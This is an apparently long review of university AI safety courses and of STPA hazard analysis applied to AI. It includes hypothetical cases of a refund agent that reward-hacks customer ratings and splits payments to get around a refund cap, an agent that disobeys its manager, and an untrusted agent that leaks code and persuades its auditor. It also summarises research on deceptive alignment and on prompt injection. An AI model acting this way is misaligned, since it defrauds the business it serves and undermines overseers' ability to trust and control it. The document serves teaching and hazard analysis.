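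Lebenhaft's premise is that accidents in increasingly AI-driven systems often come from unexpected interactions among parts that work perfectly. Reward hacking fits this premise. The online shop's refund agent does what its training rewarded, so it is a reliable component by the only specification its trainers gave it. Lebenhaft could use this agent as an example, although his outline mentions neither reward hacking nor training.

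### The refund agent as a controller

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, and the refund agent is simple enough to analyze using all four.

Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved will not accept, and with the hazards that can lead to them. The shop could lose money it should have kept, the goodwill of honest customers denied refunds, and its reputation for truthfulness. The two main hazards are that the shop pays claims its policy excludes and that it refuses claims its policy allows. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shop must not pay claims that its policy excludes". If analysts listed only the first hazard, a tool that refused every claim would meet their constraint.

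They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The agent controls payments. It can pay a claim, refuse it or pass it to a clerk, and it gets information about the claim from the customer's messages and the order record. The reviewers and the support manager control the agent. They can change its instructions or switch it off, and they get back a sample of chats with ratings. The diagram makes it easy to see that the agent gets no information from the courier and that the reviewers don't get the finance department's monthly total.

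The third step is to ask how each command could become unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts for this, applied here to the command "pay the refund".

| How the command goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent refuses a customer whose parcel never arrived |
| The controller gives it and causes a hazard | The agent pays a customer who signed for the parcel and kept the goods |
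| The timing or order is wrong | The agent pays for a return before the goods come back |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A single payment has no duration, but a monthly credit could run on after the complaint is settled |

Analysts write these *unsafe control actions* down without yet asking what causes them or whether anyone already guards against them.

The last step is to work out why a controller would act this way. In Thomas's basic control loop, a controller has a *process model* (its beliefs about the thing it controls) and a *control algorithm*, which picks a command given those beliefs. His example is a landing accident like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which the computer's rule for cutting the thrusters was reasonable but its belief that it had landed was false. The refund agent might likewise wrongly believe that a parcel is lost because it cannot see the courier's record.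 It might also see the signature and pay anyway, or a clerk with a queue of angry customers might override its correct refusal. Each of these is a *loss scenario*, and each calls for a different fix. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposed a more formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers may get stuck on it.

### Where a wrong goal enters

If the agent is the controller, a wrong goal is a fault in its control algorithm. The shop can test for this by giving the agent the courier's record. If the bad refunds stop, the agent probably had a false belief. If they continue, training has probably taught it to pay whatever the record shows. The test may not separate the two causes cleanly, because training that rewards payouts also rewards an agent that never looks up the record, which makes a wrong goal look like a false belief.

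To find out how the agent acquired this goal, the analysts need a second control loop, in which the developers are the controller, training is the process they control, the reward is one of their control actions, and test results are the feedback. The unsafe control action is "the developers reward the agent for customer ratings that do not depend on the refund policy". One plausible scenario is that the developers believed ratings reflected good service and never tested the agent on customers who had signed for their parcels.

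Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe misalignment in this way. The wording of Toronto's ninth topic is so close to theirs that Lebenhaft probably draws on their work. In their simple control system, a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. They list several ways in which the human's beliefs about the AI can be wrong:

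- The human thinks developers trained the AI for one goal, but the reward function encoded a slightly different one, and the tests could not tell the two apart.
- The reward was right, but the AI learned some other goal during training.
- The AI knows when it is undergoing tests and behaves well until the tests are over.

Alignment researchers call these three problems outer misalignment, inner misalignment and deceptive alignment. Barrett and colleagues turn them into questions an engineer can work with, asking what someone believed about the system and what feedback would have corrected that belief.

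Their model leaves out AI controllers, so a student who learned it at Toronto would draw the refund case with the agent at the bottom instead of the top. Both drawings are correct, because the agent controls payments and the reviewers control the agent. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI may have both roles. A teacher needs to say which loop the class is discussing, because the same wrong goal is a faulty control algorithm when the agent is the controller and a faulty human belief when the reviewers are.

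STPA does not explain why training on one goal produced another. It also cannot show how likely that was, whether it would happen more often in a larger model, or whether a new reward would fix it. Barrett and colleagues explicitly do not try to address alignment. They also set aside the question of whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems at all.

One of their own lists, of cases in which an AI does not carry out a command, shows why this matters. For example, the shop's manager might tell the agent to stop all refunds over the holidays, and the agent might pay one anyway. The agent may have recognised that the instruction would break a constraint the shop itself accepts, such as a legal duty to refund. Its developers may have trained it on only some of the shop's goals. It may have the right goals in the wrong order, with customer satisfaction above obedience. Or it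 may be pursuing a goal of its own and obeying only when that doesn't interfere with it. The control diagram is identical in all four cases, but the sensible response ranges from correcting the manager to withdrawing the agent. To choose a response, the shop would need agent-level evidence from varied tests or from inspecting the model's internals.

Analysts can also use agent-level analysis to predict where else problems might occur. A model that has learned to please customers may waive delivery fees and promise dates the warehouse can't meet. Using STPA, analysts would find those problems only as they worked through each command in turn.

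### What STPA has added to the study of frontier AI

The most detailed comparison is in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applies STPA to a scenario for which AI control researchers had already sketched a safety case. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent it does not trust to run experiments on secret code, and the danger is that the agent sends the code outside the company. Automated monitors and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius listed six losses, such as stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation, mapped the controllers, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes.

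Several of the causes were organisational. In one scenario, the company's safety team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because an important project is unfinished. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the heads of research. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve bad work. Tests of the model could show that it is persuasive, but not that the company lets it deal with the same auditor for months while nobody checks the auditor's decisions. In a third, an ordinary software bug causes a command to clear the agent's memory to fail, and the system cannot confirm that the memory is gone.

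Mylius's analysis is good evidence that STPA leads people to look at chains of command, but it does not show whether STPA beats another careful method. The original researchers did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not hard. Mylius picked the four actions for illustration, worked from a published description instead of a real company, and does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. A fair comparison would require running both methods on a real deployment, and he recommends a pilot study inside an AI company. The closest example he cites is a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

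Barrett and colleagues add causes that build up slowly. Operators may realize they should switch a system off but leave it running because the business depends on it. A regulator may relax a rule after a quiet period that was only luck. They tried their list of causes on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chats for bomb threats, and found that many entries applied. Because they wrote both the list and the case, this shows little more than that the list is usable.

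No comparable study starts from an STPA analysis and asks what alignment research would add. Barrett and colleagues give an indirect answer, because many of their prompts come from that research, including those on deception, hidden capabilities, and a model's awareness of its own situation. Analysts using STPA already ask whether feedback is missing, late or wrong, and safety engineers know that people hide mistakes from their managers. But an engineer who has read only about valves and aircraft is likely to treat a model's test score as a sensor reading and miss the possibility that the model has detected that it is being tested.

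Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA so that the agent's motives matter as little as possible. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value prompt news. This gives two requirements, which they rewrite as rules that software can enforce:

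- No email may contain information that is private from its recipient, unless the user confirms it.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee once.

Doshi and colleagues propose a program outside the agent that would check every action against a set of rules before it happens. In a formal model of this design, an automated search quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when no rules applied, and found none when they did. This result holds only if every tool labels its data correctly, and only for sequences up to a set length. They had not yet built the program for a working agent.

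Such rules hold whether the model is careless, confused or badly trained, which is an advantage over retraining, but they cover only the hazards that someone anticipated. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might move an important meeting, and neither rule prevents that. If developers had trained the agent to minimise complaints, it might learn to move the meetings of people who never complain, while still sending each of them a prompt, discreet email.

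### Alignment in a hazard-analysis class

Christian Kästner, who worked on the calendar study, also teaches *Machine Learning in Production* (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University, a course for software engineers and data scientists who want to turn models into working products. One of its lectures covers both reward hacking and hazard analysis. The spring 2026 schedule includes a lecture on planning for mistakes in January and one on safety in March.

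The fall 2024 slides for *Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, open with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Sherry Wu and Kästner explain side effects and reward hacking with examples such as a game-playing program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. They then treat alignment as a requirements problem, in which engineers identify who the system affects, anticipate side effects and limit what the system may do. They add that better requirements are unlikely to be the whole solution. The rest of the lecture is about systems. It describes a delivery robot that trapped a wheelchair user on a road near the university, which the lecturers use to show that safety depends on what a machine does to its surroundings. They later teach two older methods: FMEA, which lists the ways each component can fail, and HAZOP, which uses guide words such as "late" and "reverse" to imagine deviations.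 For machine learning, they add guide words such as "perturbed" and "incapable".

Treating alignment as a requirements problem helps students who already know how to write requirements. For the refund agent, it would lead them to notice that nobody wrote the policy into the reward. It helps less when the requirements are right but the model learns something else, which is the second case in Barrett and colleagues' list.

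*Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), the course's lecture on mistakes, is more dismissive of causes. It teaches only the early steps of STPA, from stakeholders and their values to losses and requirements, and then switches to fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it. Its summary is that machine learning components will eventually make mistakes and that the "reasons barely matter". This is sound advice for a vision system that sometimes misses a passenger's arm in a train door, since a pressure sensor will stop the door whatever the camera got wrong. It is worse advice for a system that responds to its safeguards, because the reason for a mistake can then determine whether a safeguard works. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100. An agent that makes random mistakes will overpay by at most $100 a time, but an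 agent that has learned to satisfy customers may get around the cap by paying a $300 claim in three instalments.

One class exercise comes close to combining the system-level and agent-level views. Students draw a fault tree for a music service that must not feature generated songs with lyrics denigrating minorities. The tree must include at least one event that involves machine learning and at least one that does not, and students then add a safeguard. In most trees, the machine learning branch will probably end at "the model produced a bad lyric". Kaestner and Vasilescu note in their bonus slides that a fault tree could also explore why a prediction was wrong, and one more level on that branch would bring in the training data and the reward.

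The University of Southern California's *Artificial Intelligence System Safety* is a shorter course for working engineers and managers who already know system safety. It ran for four and a half days in March 2026. The course first surveys AI techniques, including reinforcement learning and agents, then covers risk assessment and hazard analysis. The listed methods do not include STPA. One stated aim is to establish why AI is "just another tool" in a suite of software functions.

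The outline also distinguishes "AI System Safety", which concerns loss of life or property, illness and environmental damage, from "AI Safety", which concerns what is illegal, immoral or unethical. These terms divide the subject by kind of harm, whereas the agent-level and system-level views divide it by kind of cause, and the two divisions do not match. For example, the same training reward could lead the refund agent to pay a false claim, so that the shop loses property, and to promise a customer money that will never arrive, which is unethical. The definitions would place these two failures in different subjects, and a wrong objective has no obvious place in either.

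### Coherence in the three courses

None of the three courses seems to have published results showing whether students can apply both views to one failure, so the judgments in the table cover only what teachers planned, as recorded in course outlines and slides.

| Course | Something that recurs | Graded work that needs both views | The conflict between the views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | The control loop, from drug recalls to AI | None listed | Argues against older accident models; alignment research is absent from the outline |
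| Southern California | Hazard analysis, late in the week | No assessment listed | Separates the terms by type of harm |
| Carnegie Mellon | The model as an unreliable component | Possible in exams, not clearly required | Takes a side on existential risk and recasts alignment as requirements |

The Toronto course has the strongest common thread of the three, and a student who can draw a control loop by the ninth topic is ready to ask where an AI's goals belong in it. Time may be short, because Mylius estimates that someone already working in system safety needs a few weeks of training or self-study to learn STPA adequately, and many of Lebenhaft's students will have less experience than that.

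At Carnegie Mellon in 2026, the lecture on mistakes came before the first midterm and the safety lecture after it, and the second midterm covered only material taught after the first. If the safety lecture kept its earlier content, students could study hazard analysis for one exam and reward hacking for the other without having to connect the two. The topics listed for the individual assignments and the group project, which make up 65% of the grade, include requirements, security, explainability and fairness, but not safety or alignment by name.

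Wu and Kästner openly tell students that existential risk is not a real concern for the products the course covers. They cite one estimate of that risk and quote critics who call the concern a distraction. Students learn that researchers disagree, but they don't hear the strongest reply, that a model's learned goals can make ordinary safeguards fail in ordinary products too.

Toronto could combine the two views with a small change to its second term paper. Students already use a frontier model as an assistant for STPA, and they could also apply STPA to the assistant, which can itself fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this for a similar tool, whose controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and an on-call engineer. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description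 that steered the results. These are faults in the tool around the model. Students would also have to explain why the model wrote a plausible hazard list that omitted an important hazard, and the control diagram would not be enough to explain that.

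## Technical and societal topics in separate weeks: Harvard's CS 2881R

Boaz Barak's graduate course at Harvard, CS 2881R, has no single method, unlike a hazard-analysis course, where students learn one method and later apply it to AI. Barak gave each topic its own week and often invited someone who works on the topic to help teach it. An economist can explain job losses better than an alignment researcher can. But students who hear about reward hacking one week and the labour market the next, from different people, may never connect the two.

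Barak is a computer scientist who works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. Before the first edition of the course, he asked for ideas in *Call for suggestions*, where he described his aims as "somewhat conflicting". He wanted to cover malfunction, misuse, bias, surveillance, arms races, misalignment and loss of control. He also wanted to discuss policy and learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety.

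The course first ran in autumn 2025. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took part, half of them experienced undergraduates. Applicants had to reproduce a published result on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The whole class therefore knew how to train a model before the first lecture.

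### Thirteen sessions

The table sorts the topics in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), the published schedule, by the view that dominates each of them.

| Date | Topic | Main view | Listed guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Introduction | Both | |
| 11 September | Training of modern language models | Agent-level | |
| 18 September | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Both | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
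| 25 September | Model specifications and compliance | Agent-level | |
| 2 October | Content policies | System-level | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
| 9 October | Recursive self-improvement | Both | |
| 16 October | Capabilities and safety | Both | |
| 23 October | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Agent-level | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| 30 October | Economic impacts | System-level | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
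| 6 November | Interpretability | Agent-level | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI) |
| 13 November | Emotional reliance and persuasion | Both | |
| 20 November | Military and surveillance uses | System-level | |
| 4 December | Possible futures of AI, student projects | Both | |

When a class exercise overran in the fourth session, Barak moved the material on catastrophic risks and on responsible scaling (companies' commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable) to 16 October. The entry for 13 November lists regulation, standards and audits under the title "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", probably a remnant of an earlier plan.

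The session on security comes closest to combining the two views. Its listed topics include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page. Both exploit the model's behaviour. The topics also include work that falls to an organisation, such as protecting a model's weights from theft and defence in depth, the layering of safeguards that the Swiss cheese model illustrates.

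Barak's schedule compares these attacks with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form and the site runs it. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. If a customer of the online shop writes "the manager has already approved this refund", training can make the agent less likely to act on this claim, but only a check outside the model can establish whether a manager approved the refund. Students therefore need both the agent-level view, which covers the training, and the system-level view, which covers the outside check.

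The session on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, also mixed the two. One question was whether a model needs broad abilities to automate AI research or only narrow coding skill. The readings then covered economic models of how fast progress could become. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, Joshua Qin's published notes on the session, discusses when efficiency gains lead to progress that speeds itself up. That depends on the models' abilities, but also on money, chips and the work that people still have to do.

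From late October the sessions alternated more sharply between technical and societal topics, with reward hacking one week, the economy the next, and then interpretability. The session on content policies was better placed because it followed one on *model specifications*, the documents in which a company sets out how its model should behave. Students had just written their own specifications in groups, so they could ask the following week who decides such rules and who enforces them.

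### Links between the weeks

Barak opened the course with readings that give two pictures of AI's future, as described by Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, students who wrote up the first session. In one, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to spread slowly through society, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they want governments to build up society's capacity to absorb shocks. The other, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they surpass humans within about five years, while the United States and China race each other.

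The two readings make a good start because their disagreement concerns both models and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes. A student objected on similar grounds that the timeline in *AI 2027* was too short, since new technology takes time to adopt. Wang replied that the failure in the scenario comes from competition and from AI systems that companies may use only inside their own laboratories, without any public adoption. His reply combines a system-level cause, the race, with a claim about what the models could do. It also shows that the readings do not correspond neatly to the system-level and agent-level views, since *AI 2027*, the more alarming of the two, relies heavily on the behaviour of companies and governments.

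In his first lecture, Barak divided safeguards into those at the level of the model, the system and society. He also listed failures, roughly from the classic to those that sound like science fiction: hacked models and misuse, then reward hacking, then job losses, arms races and models that scheme. The schedule does not follow the three levels, but they could have linked the sessions if Barak had returned to them each week, much as the levels link the chapters of Hendrycks's textbook.

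He had two other ideas for a common thread, measurement and scale, and promised a particular focus on them in the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, which he wrote for prospective students in July 2025. Students should ask whether each safety problem gets better or worse as AI systems grow, and whether each safeguard would work better or worse. By growth he meant more data and computing power, greater capabilities, and wider use and influence.

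Scale is a promising link because it involves wider use. Suppose the online shop's two reviewers can read 100 chats a day between them. When the refund agent handles 1,000 chats a day, they see a tenth of them, and at 10,000 they see a hundredth, even though nobody has changed the model. Meanwhile, a more capable model may understand the refund policy better, or may find subtler ways to please customers. A student who asks Barak's question about scale has to consider the staff and the model together. Students seem to have retained some of this. When Harvard asked them at the end of term which aspects of AI safety mattered most to them, one named scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models as they become more capable. Another wondered whether researchers would need test sets kept permanently offline so that no model can train on them.

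The weekly experiments gave students a more practical link. In most sessions, a group of about four spent roughly 15 minutes presenting experiments they had run on that week's topic. Barak encouraged them to include failures, because researchers usually hear only about finished work. At the first session, Valerio Pepe asked whether emergent misalignment also works in reverse. He trained a small model on 6,000 bioethics questions, using answers the same model had written with four ethical principles in its instructions. Its alignment score on questions about environmental policy, which the training data did not cover, rose from 77.6 to 82.4. A copy of the same small model graded the answers, so the result is suggestive at best, but the experiment was a good exercise for a class that had just reproduced emergent misalignment.

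Experiments like this connect a lecture to practice but don't link the technical weeks to the societal ones. For the session on content policies, Barak planned to test models, possibly with jailbreaks. Such a test can show that a model breaks a rule, but not how a platform's staff write the rule, handle appeals or decide which violations to ignore. The schedule listed the experiments for economics and military uses as still to be determined.

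The day after the fourth session, Barak wrote *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, in which he called the course a "tasting menu" and admitted that many of its topics deserved a course of their own. He worried that students learned less when lectures became too philosophical. In the comments, he explained that he did not want outside speakers to give their "canned talks". He wanted each lecture to be coherent and to fit with what students had already seen, which was one reason he taught many sessions himself. By the end of term, however, most lectures relied heavily on guests, according to Rinberg.

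### What the students built

The graded work was mostly about models. For the midterm project, each group replicated one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as testing the result on a different model. For the final project, groups could do a longer replication of this kind or attempt new research, and they submitted a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster.

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) presents 19 projects. Students studied hidden traits that pass from one model to another, how to identify which model wrote a text, and reasoning that conceals what a model is doing. One group found that an alternative training method avoided the reward hacking they saw with a standard method, but only within a narrow range of settings.

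Two projects started from how people use models. One group reproduced and extended a study of "AI-induced psychosis", in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, and tested three ways to make four models less likely to confirm them. The best one cut confirmation by 47%. The other project tested five models on drafting legal complaints for people who go to court without a lawyer. The models usually stated enough facts to support a claim, but they relied on invented case law at rates from 5% to over 30%.

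The legal project comes closest to needing both views. It attributes the risk partly to users' lack of training to check what a model writes. In another page, the students could have examined why a court accepts a filing that cites a nonexistent case, and whether the court's filing software could check citations against a database. They measured only the models' output, which was reasonable for a project that had about a month.

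Rinberg's account of the grading helps explain the imbalance. He wanted assignments that are "hard to do and easy to verify", and found that recreating a paper's main figure came fairly close. That works for a paper on jailbreak success rates, but an analysis of why a company's reviewers missed a problem has no figure to recreate, so teachers who grade this way will tend to get agent-level work, even in a course that spends several weeks on society. Rinberg also noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics from class, such as persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. His suggested projects included a benchmark for AI scams and a test of a theory of how misinformation spreads, but only about five groups chose anything from his list.

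### The official evaluation

Course evaluations are the only published results from the first edition. Harvard (2025) sent its standard form to 65 students, and 44 (68%) answered at least part of it. Students rated each item from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

| Item | Ratings | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
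| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

Of the 35 students who rated the course overall, 23 gave it the top mark. Ratings for feedback were weaker. One student wrote "Barely any feedback", although another called the feedback thorough. Students rated the course's difficulty 2.78 out of 5 on average, perhaps lower than for most graduate courses, and worked about five and a half hours a week outside class.

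The comments are better evidence of coherence than the numbers are. One student, who had arrived with an interest in algorithmic bias, environmental impact and privacy, found that the course clarified "the relationship between the technical research and these more practical social or policy concerns". Another found the economists' talks and Reslan's talk on policy particularly eye-opening. A third still thought at the end that AI was "a normal technology" for the immediate future and would do harm through job losses, scams and cyberattacks. That phrase comes from the first week's reading, so at least one student still had the opening contrast in mind at the end of the term.

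Other students were less convinced, and one described the assignments as "a bit disjoint from what happened in the class". The same wording appears under several headings of the form, so it probably came from one person. That student also thought the course treated industry research on AI safety "as gospel" and wanted much more open argument, which the recording of nearly every session for YouTube discouraged. Another student found the lectures "very speculative, especially those on societal impacts", and asked for problem sets or more technical teaching. Barak could hardly have made more time for both debate and technical teaching within the same 13 sessions.

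The complaint about debate does not seem to have been typical. In response to one question, 27 of 29 students said they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. But that question did not cover whether they had enough time to speak, and several students who answered Rinberg's separate survey also wanted more chance to question guests.

The overall mean is good news for Barak but weak evidence of what students learned. The students had competed for places, so they were probably keener than an average class. Thirty of the 65 gave no overall rating. If those 30 would have averaged about 3.5, the course's mean would have matched the department's 3.99, although the department's figure is presumably missing ratings too. The famous speakers may also have raised the ratings, as may the snacks and coffee that one student mentioned gratefully. Most importantly, Harvard did not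 ask students to explain anything, so a student could enjoy both the reward hacking lecture and the economics lecture, give the course a 5, and be unable to say how the two topics are related.

Rinberg's own survey is more relevant. He received replies from 21 of 69 students and had ChatGPT summarise them, with very little filtering afterwards. According to the summary, the course gave students a clearer picture of how engineering, interpretability, alignment and governance fit together. A course that teaches these topics in separate weeks needs that result, but Rinberg does not report how many students said so, and a student's impression that the topics fit together is weaker evidence than a piece of work that combines them.

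### Advice for the next edition, and the 2026 course

Rinberg would keep the general structure. He recommends starting final projects before the beginning of November, sharing grading rubrics when work is assigned, and enforcing the readings a little more. He thinks the weekly presentations would have benefited most from more structure. Groups put a lot of work into them for no credit, so he would offer extra marks or let a presentation replace the midterm project. That change could help connect the system-level and agent-level views, because the presentations are the only student work already tied to each week's topic. For example, a group assigned to the economics session would have to run an experiment related to economics.

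He also warns other universities that the course takes a lot of work to run. It had one professor and four teaching fellows, and most groups brought their projects to him, so he strictly limited meetings to 30 minutes. But he believes a very similar course could work without famous guests.

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. The posts that Barak (2026) published on the first six lectures show a new order.

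| Lecture | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 2 | Training of language models | Cyber capabilities (Nicholas Carlini) |
| 3 | Robustness and security | Training and inference (Barak) |
| 4 | Model specifications | Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories (Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo) |
| 5 | Content policies | Economics of AI (Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones) |
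| 6 | Recursive self-improvement | Grading, reward hacking and alignment (John Schulman) |

The new order makes it easier to connect self-improvement with economics. In 2025, the two topics were three weeks apart. In 2026, the economists came a week after Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Jones co-wrote a paper on AI and economic growth that was on the 2025 reading list for self-improvement. The paper argues that the slowest essential tasks can limit growth however quickly AI speeds up the others. Students could therefore hear a forecast of very fast progress and, a week later, one of the best-known reasons to doubt it.

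The lecture on reward hacking now comes right after the one on economics, instead of just before it. Economists have long studied what happens when an employer pays people by a measure they can inflate. In the online shop, the support manager's quarterly sales target is such a measure, and so are the customer ratings used to train the refund agent. A teacher could use the two adjacent lectures to show that the same problem appears in both the organisation and the model.

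The choice of economists also bears on the complaint that the course accepted industry research uncritically. The economics lecturer in 2025 was OpenAI's chief economist, while Brynjolfsson and Jones are university professors. Barak may not have chosen them in response to the complaint, since he had already said in 2025 that he was trying to include speakers from outside OpenAI, although OpenAI's people were easier for him to get.

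Students still publish notes on each lecture, and the economics lecture comes with code for an experiment, so at least one societal week now includes an experiment. Barak's lecture posts do not cover the graded projects, so it is unclear whether he adopted Rinberg's advice on deadlines and credit. Harvard issued its report on the 2025 edition in late December, and comparable ratings for 2026 are not yet available.

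### Coherence across separate weeks

The opening contrast was the first edition's most effective recurring idea. It framed the beginning and end of the course, since the last session returned to possible futures of AI, and at least one student was still using its terms in December. Scale might have worked better because it applies to every topic on the schedule, including reward hacking and surveillance. But visiting speakers had no particular reason to bring it up, so Barak would have had to open or close each session by asking how the week's problem changes as AI systems grow.

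The separation did most harm in the graded work. No assignment required students to use both views, and the grading favoured work on models. Barak and Rinberg could change this without a new project by asking each group to add a page on who would rely on its result and what those people would have to change. For example, the students who learned to identify which model wrote a text would have to say who would run the test and what happens to someone wrongly accused because of it.

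Students heard disagreement mainly about how fast AI will progress and how strange the results will be. Dobbe and many alignment researchers disagree over whether a system can be safe with an unreliable model inside it. That dispute would have fitted well into the security session, but it is not a listed topic. Barak disclosed his possible conflict of interest in a note on the schedule, where he says he would count it a success if graduates went to work for OpenAI's competitors. Under Rinberg's post, one commenter still worried that a teacher close to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of recursive self-improvement, which the company says it wants to develop. Another replied that the connection was acceptable as long as the teacher made clear that many reasonable people find the AI companies' conduct irresponsible.

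## One sociotechnical unit in a seminar or short course

Harvard's course spent a large part of a term on societal topics by alternating weeks. A teacher with less time can keep the course mostly technical and set aside one block for the system-level view, usually called "sociotechnical". Peter Henderson did roughly this in a graduate seminar at Princeton in spring 2025, and Fazl Barez did it in a five-day course at Oxford in October 2025. Two other small courses cover similar topics without a separate unit, which helps show what such a unit adds. One is a seven-week course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo. Eleni Angelou first taught the other in 2023 in the philosophy department of Queens College, City University of New York.

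### Time, order and teachers

The Princeton count in the table leaves out the introduction and the final presentations.

| Course | Order of topics | Share for the system-level view | Who teaches that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Misuse, alignment, oversight, interpretability, deployment in context, monitoring, multi-agent systems, evaluation, governance | 2.5 of 10 sessions | Henderson; no guest listed |
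| Oxford | The alignment problem, methods, interpretability, sociotechnical aspects, guest talks | 1 of 4 teaching days | Barez, with two guest tutors whose days the syllabus does not list |
| Tokyo | Machine learning, generative models, alignment, governance | Part of 1 of 7 sessions | The course's own instructors |
| Queens College (2023) | AI basics, stakes and risks, goals and values, superintelligence and consciousness, ethics, alignment, governance | About 2 of 15 weeks | Angelou |

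The Princeton and Oxford courses spend nearly all their remaining time on the agent-level view. The Tokyo course splits that time between the agent-level view and two weeks of machine learning basics. Angelou's course spends only about three weeks on the agent-level view, covering value learning, goal-directed behaviour and technical alignment, because philosophy and forecasts of advanced AI fill most of the term.

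Henderson (2025) gave sociotechnical understanding half a session of *COS 598A* in the middle of term, on 5 March. In the first half of that afternoon's session, Barak, a guest, explained how models that reason for longer can follow safety rules more reliably. Teaching ended in April with two sessions on governance, which covered concentrated power, liability and regulation one week and economic effects the next.

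In *AI Safety and Alignment*, Barez (2025) gave the unit all of Thursday, with three hours of morning lectures on governance frameworks, the economic impact of AI and security risks, and a three-hour "policy practicum" in the afternoon. These topics are about governments and economies rather than the organisation that runs a model. A student who applied Thursday's material to the online shop could discuss which regulator should supervise refund agents, but would have no particular reason to ask why the reviewers' screen hides the order.

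Henderson's half-session is shorter but closer to engineering work. Its questions include which deployments are risky and how sociotechnical understanding should change the design of algorithms. To answer the second, students have to apply system-level findings to the model itself. The suggested readings include a case study of an algorithm that helps staff screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline, a paper on how performance pressure affects people who make decisions with AI help, and another on manipulation by models that developers optimise for user feedback. A debate panel may take two papers, and those on pressure and manipulation would make a good pair because one bears on the refund agent's reviewers and the other on its training. Students choose the papers, though, so no panel has to pair these two.

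At Princeton, system-level material also appears outside the sessions devoted to it. The reading lists for monitoring and evaluation include work on safety cases, and the alignment list includes a paper that connects alignment to incomplete contracts, a problem familiar to economists and lawyers.

### Graded work

A project by two or three students counts for half of the Princeton grade. The proposal, with a hypothesis and a plan for data and metrics, was due on 7 March, two days after the sociotechnical half-session and a month before the first governance session. A group could have proposed a study of deployment, but it would have had to think of one before the course had taught much about the subject. Henderson could move the half-session to February without giving anything up.

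Another 35% is for paper debates, and the last 15% is for participation, which includes at least four written responses to readings. Each student joins two panels, in which a presenter summarises a paper, two proponents defend it and two critics attack it as conference reviewers would. Henderson tells critics to name the experiments they think are missing. That is good advice for a paper on jailbreaks but odd for one of the governance readings, Lina Khan's law-review article on Amazon and antitrust. The article is a legal argument and doesn't need experiments, but a student trained to look for missing ones might score it low for lacking them.

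The audience scores each paper before and after the debate. The scores can show whether the debate changed people's opinion of the paper, but not whether anyone can explain a failure at both the system level and the agent level.

Oxford's doctoral students had to take part in the labs and write a 1,500-word report on an alignment failure mode of their choice. They worked on the report in their own time and in the labs after finishing the day's exercises. Monday's lab covered reward hacking and wrongly learned goals in simple simulated worlds, so a student could have chosen a topic that day and written most of the report before Thursday's governance lecture. The syllabus does not require the report to use any of Thursday's material, and students only had to take part in the practicum to complete that day.

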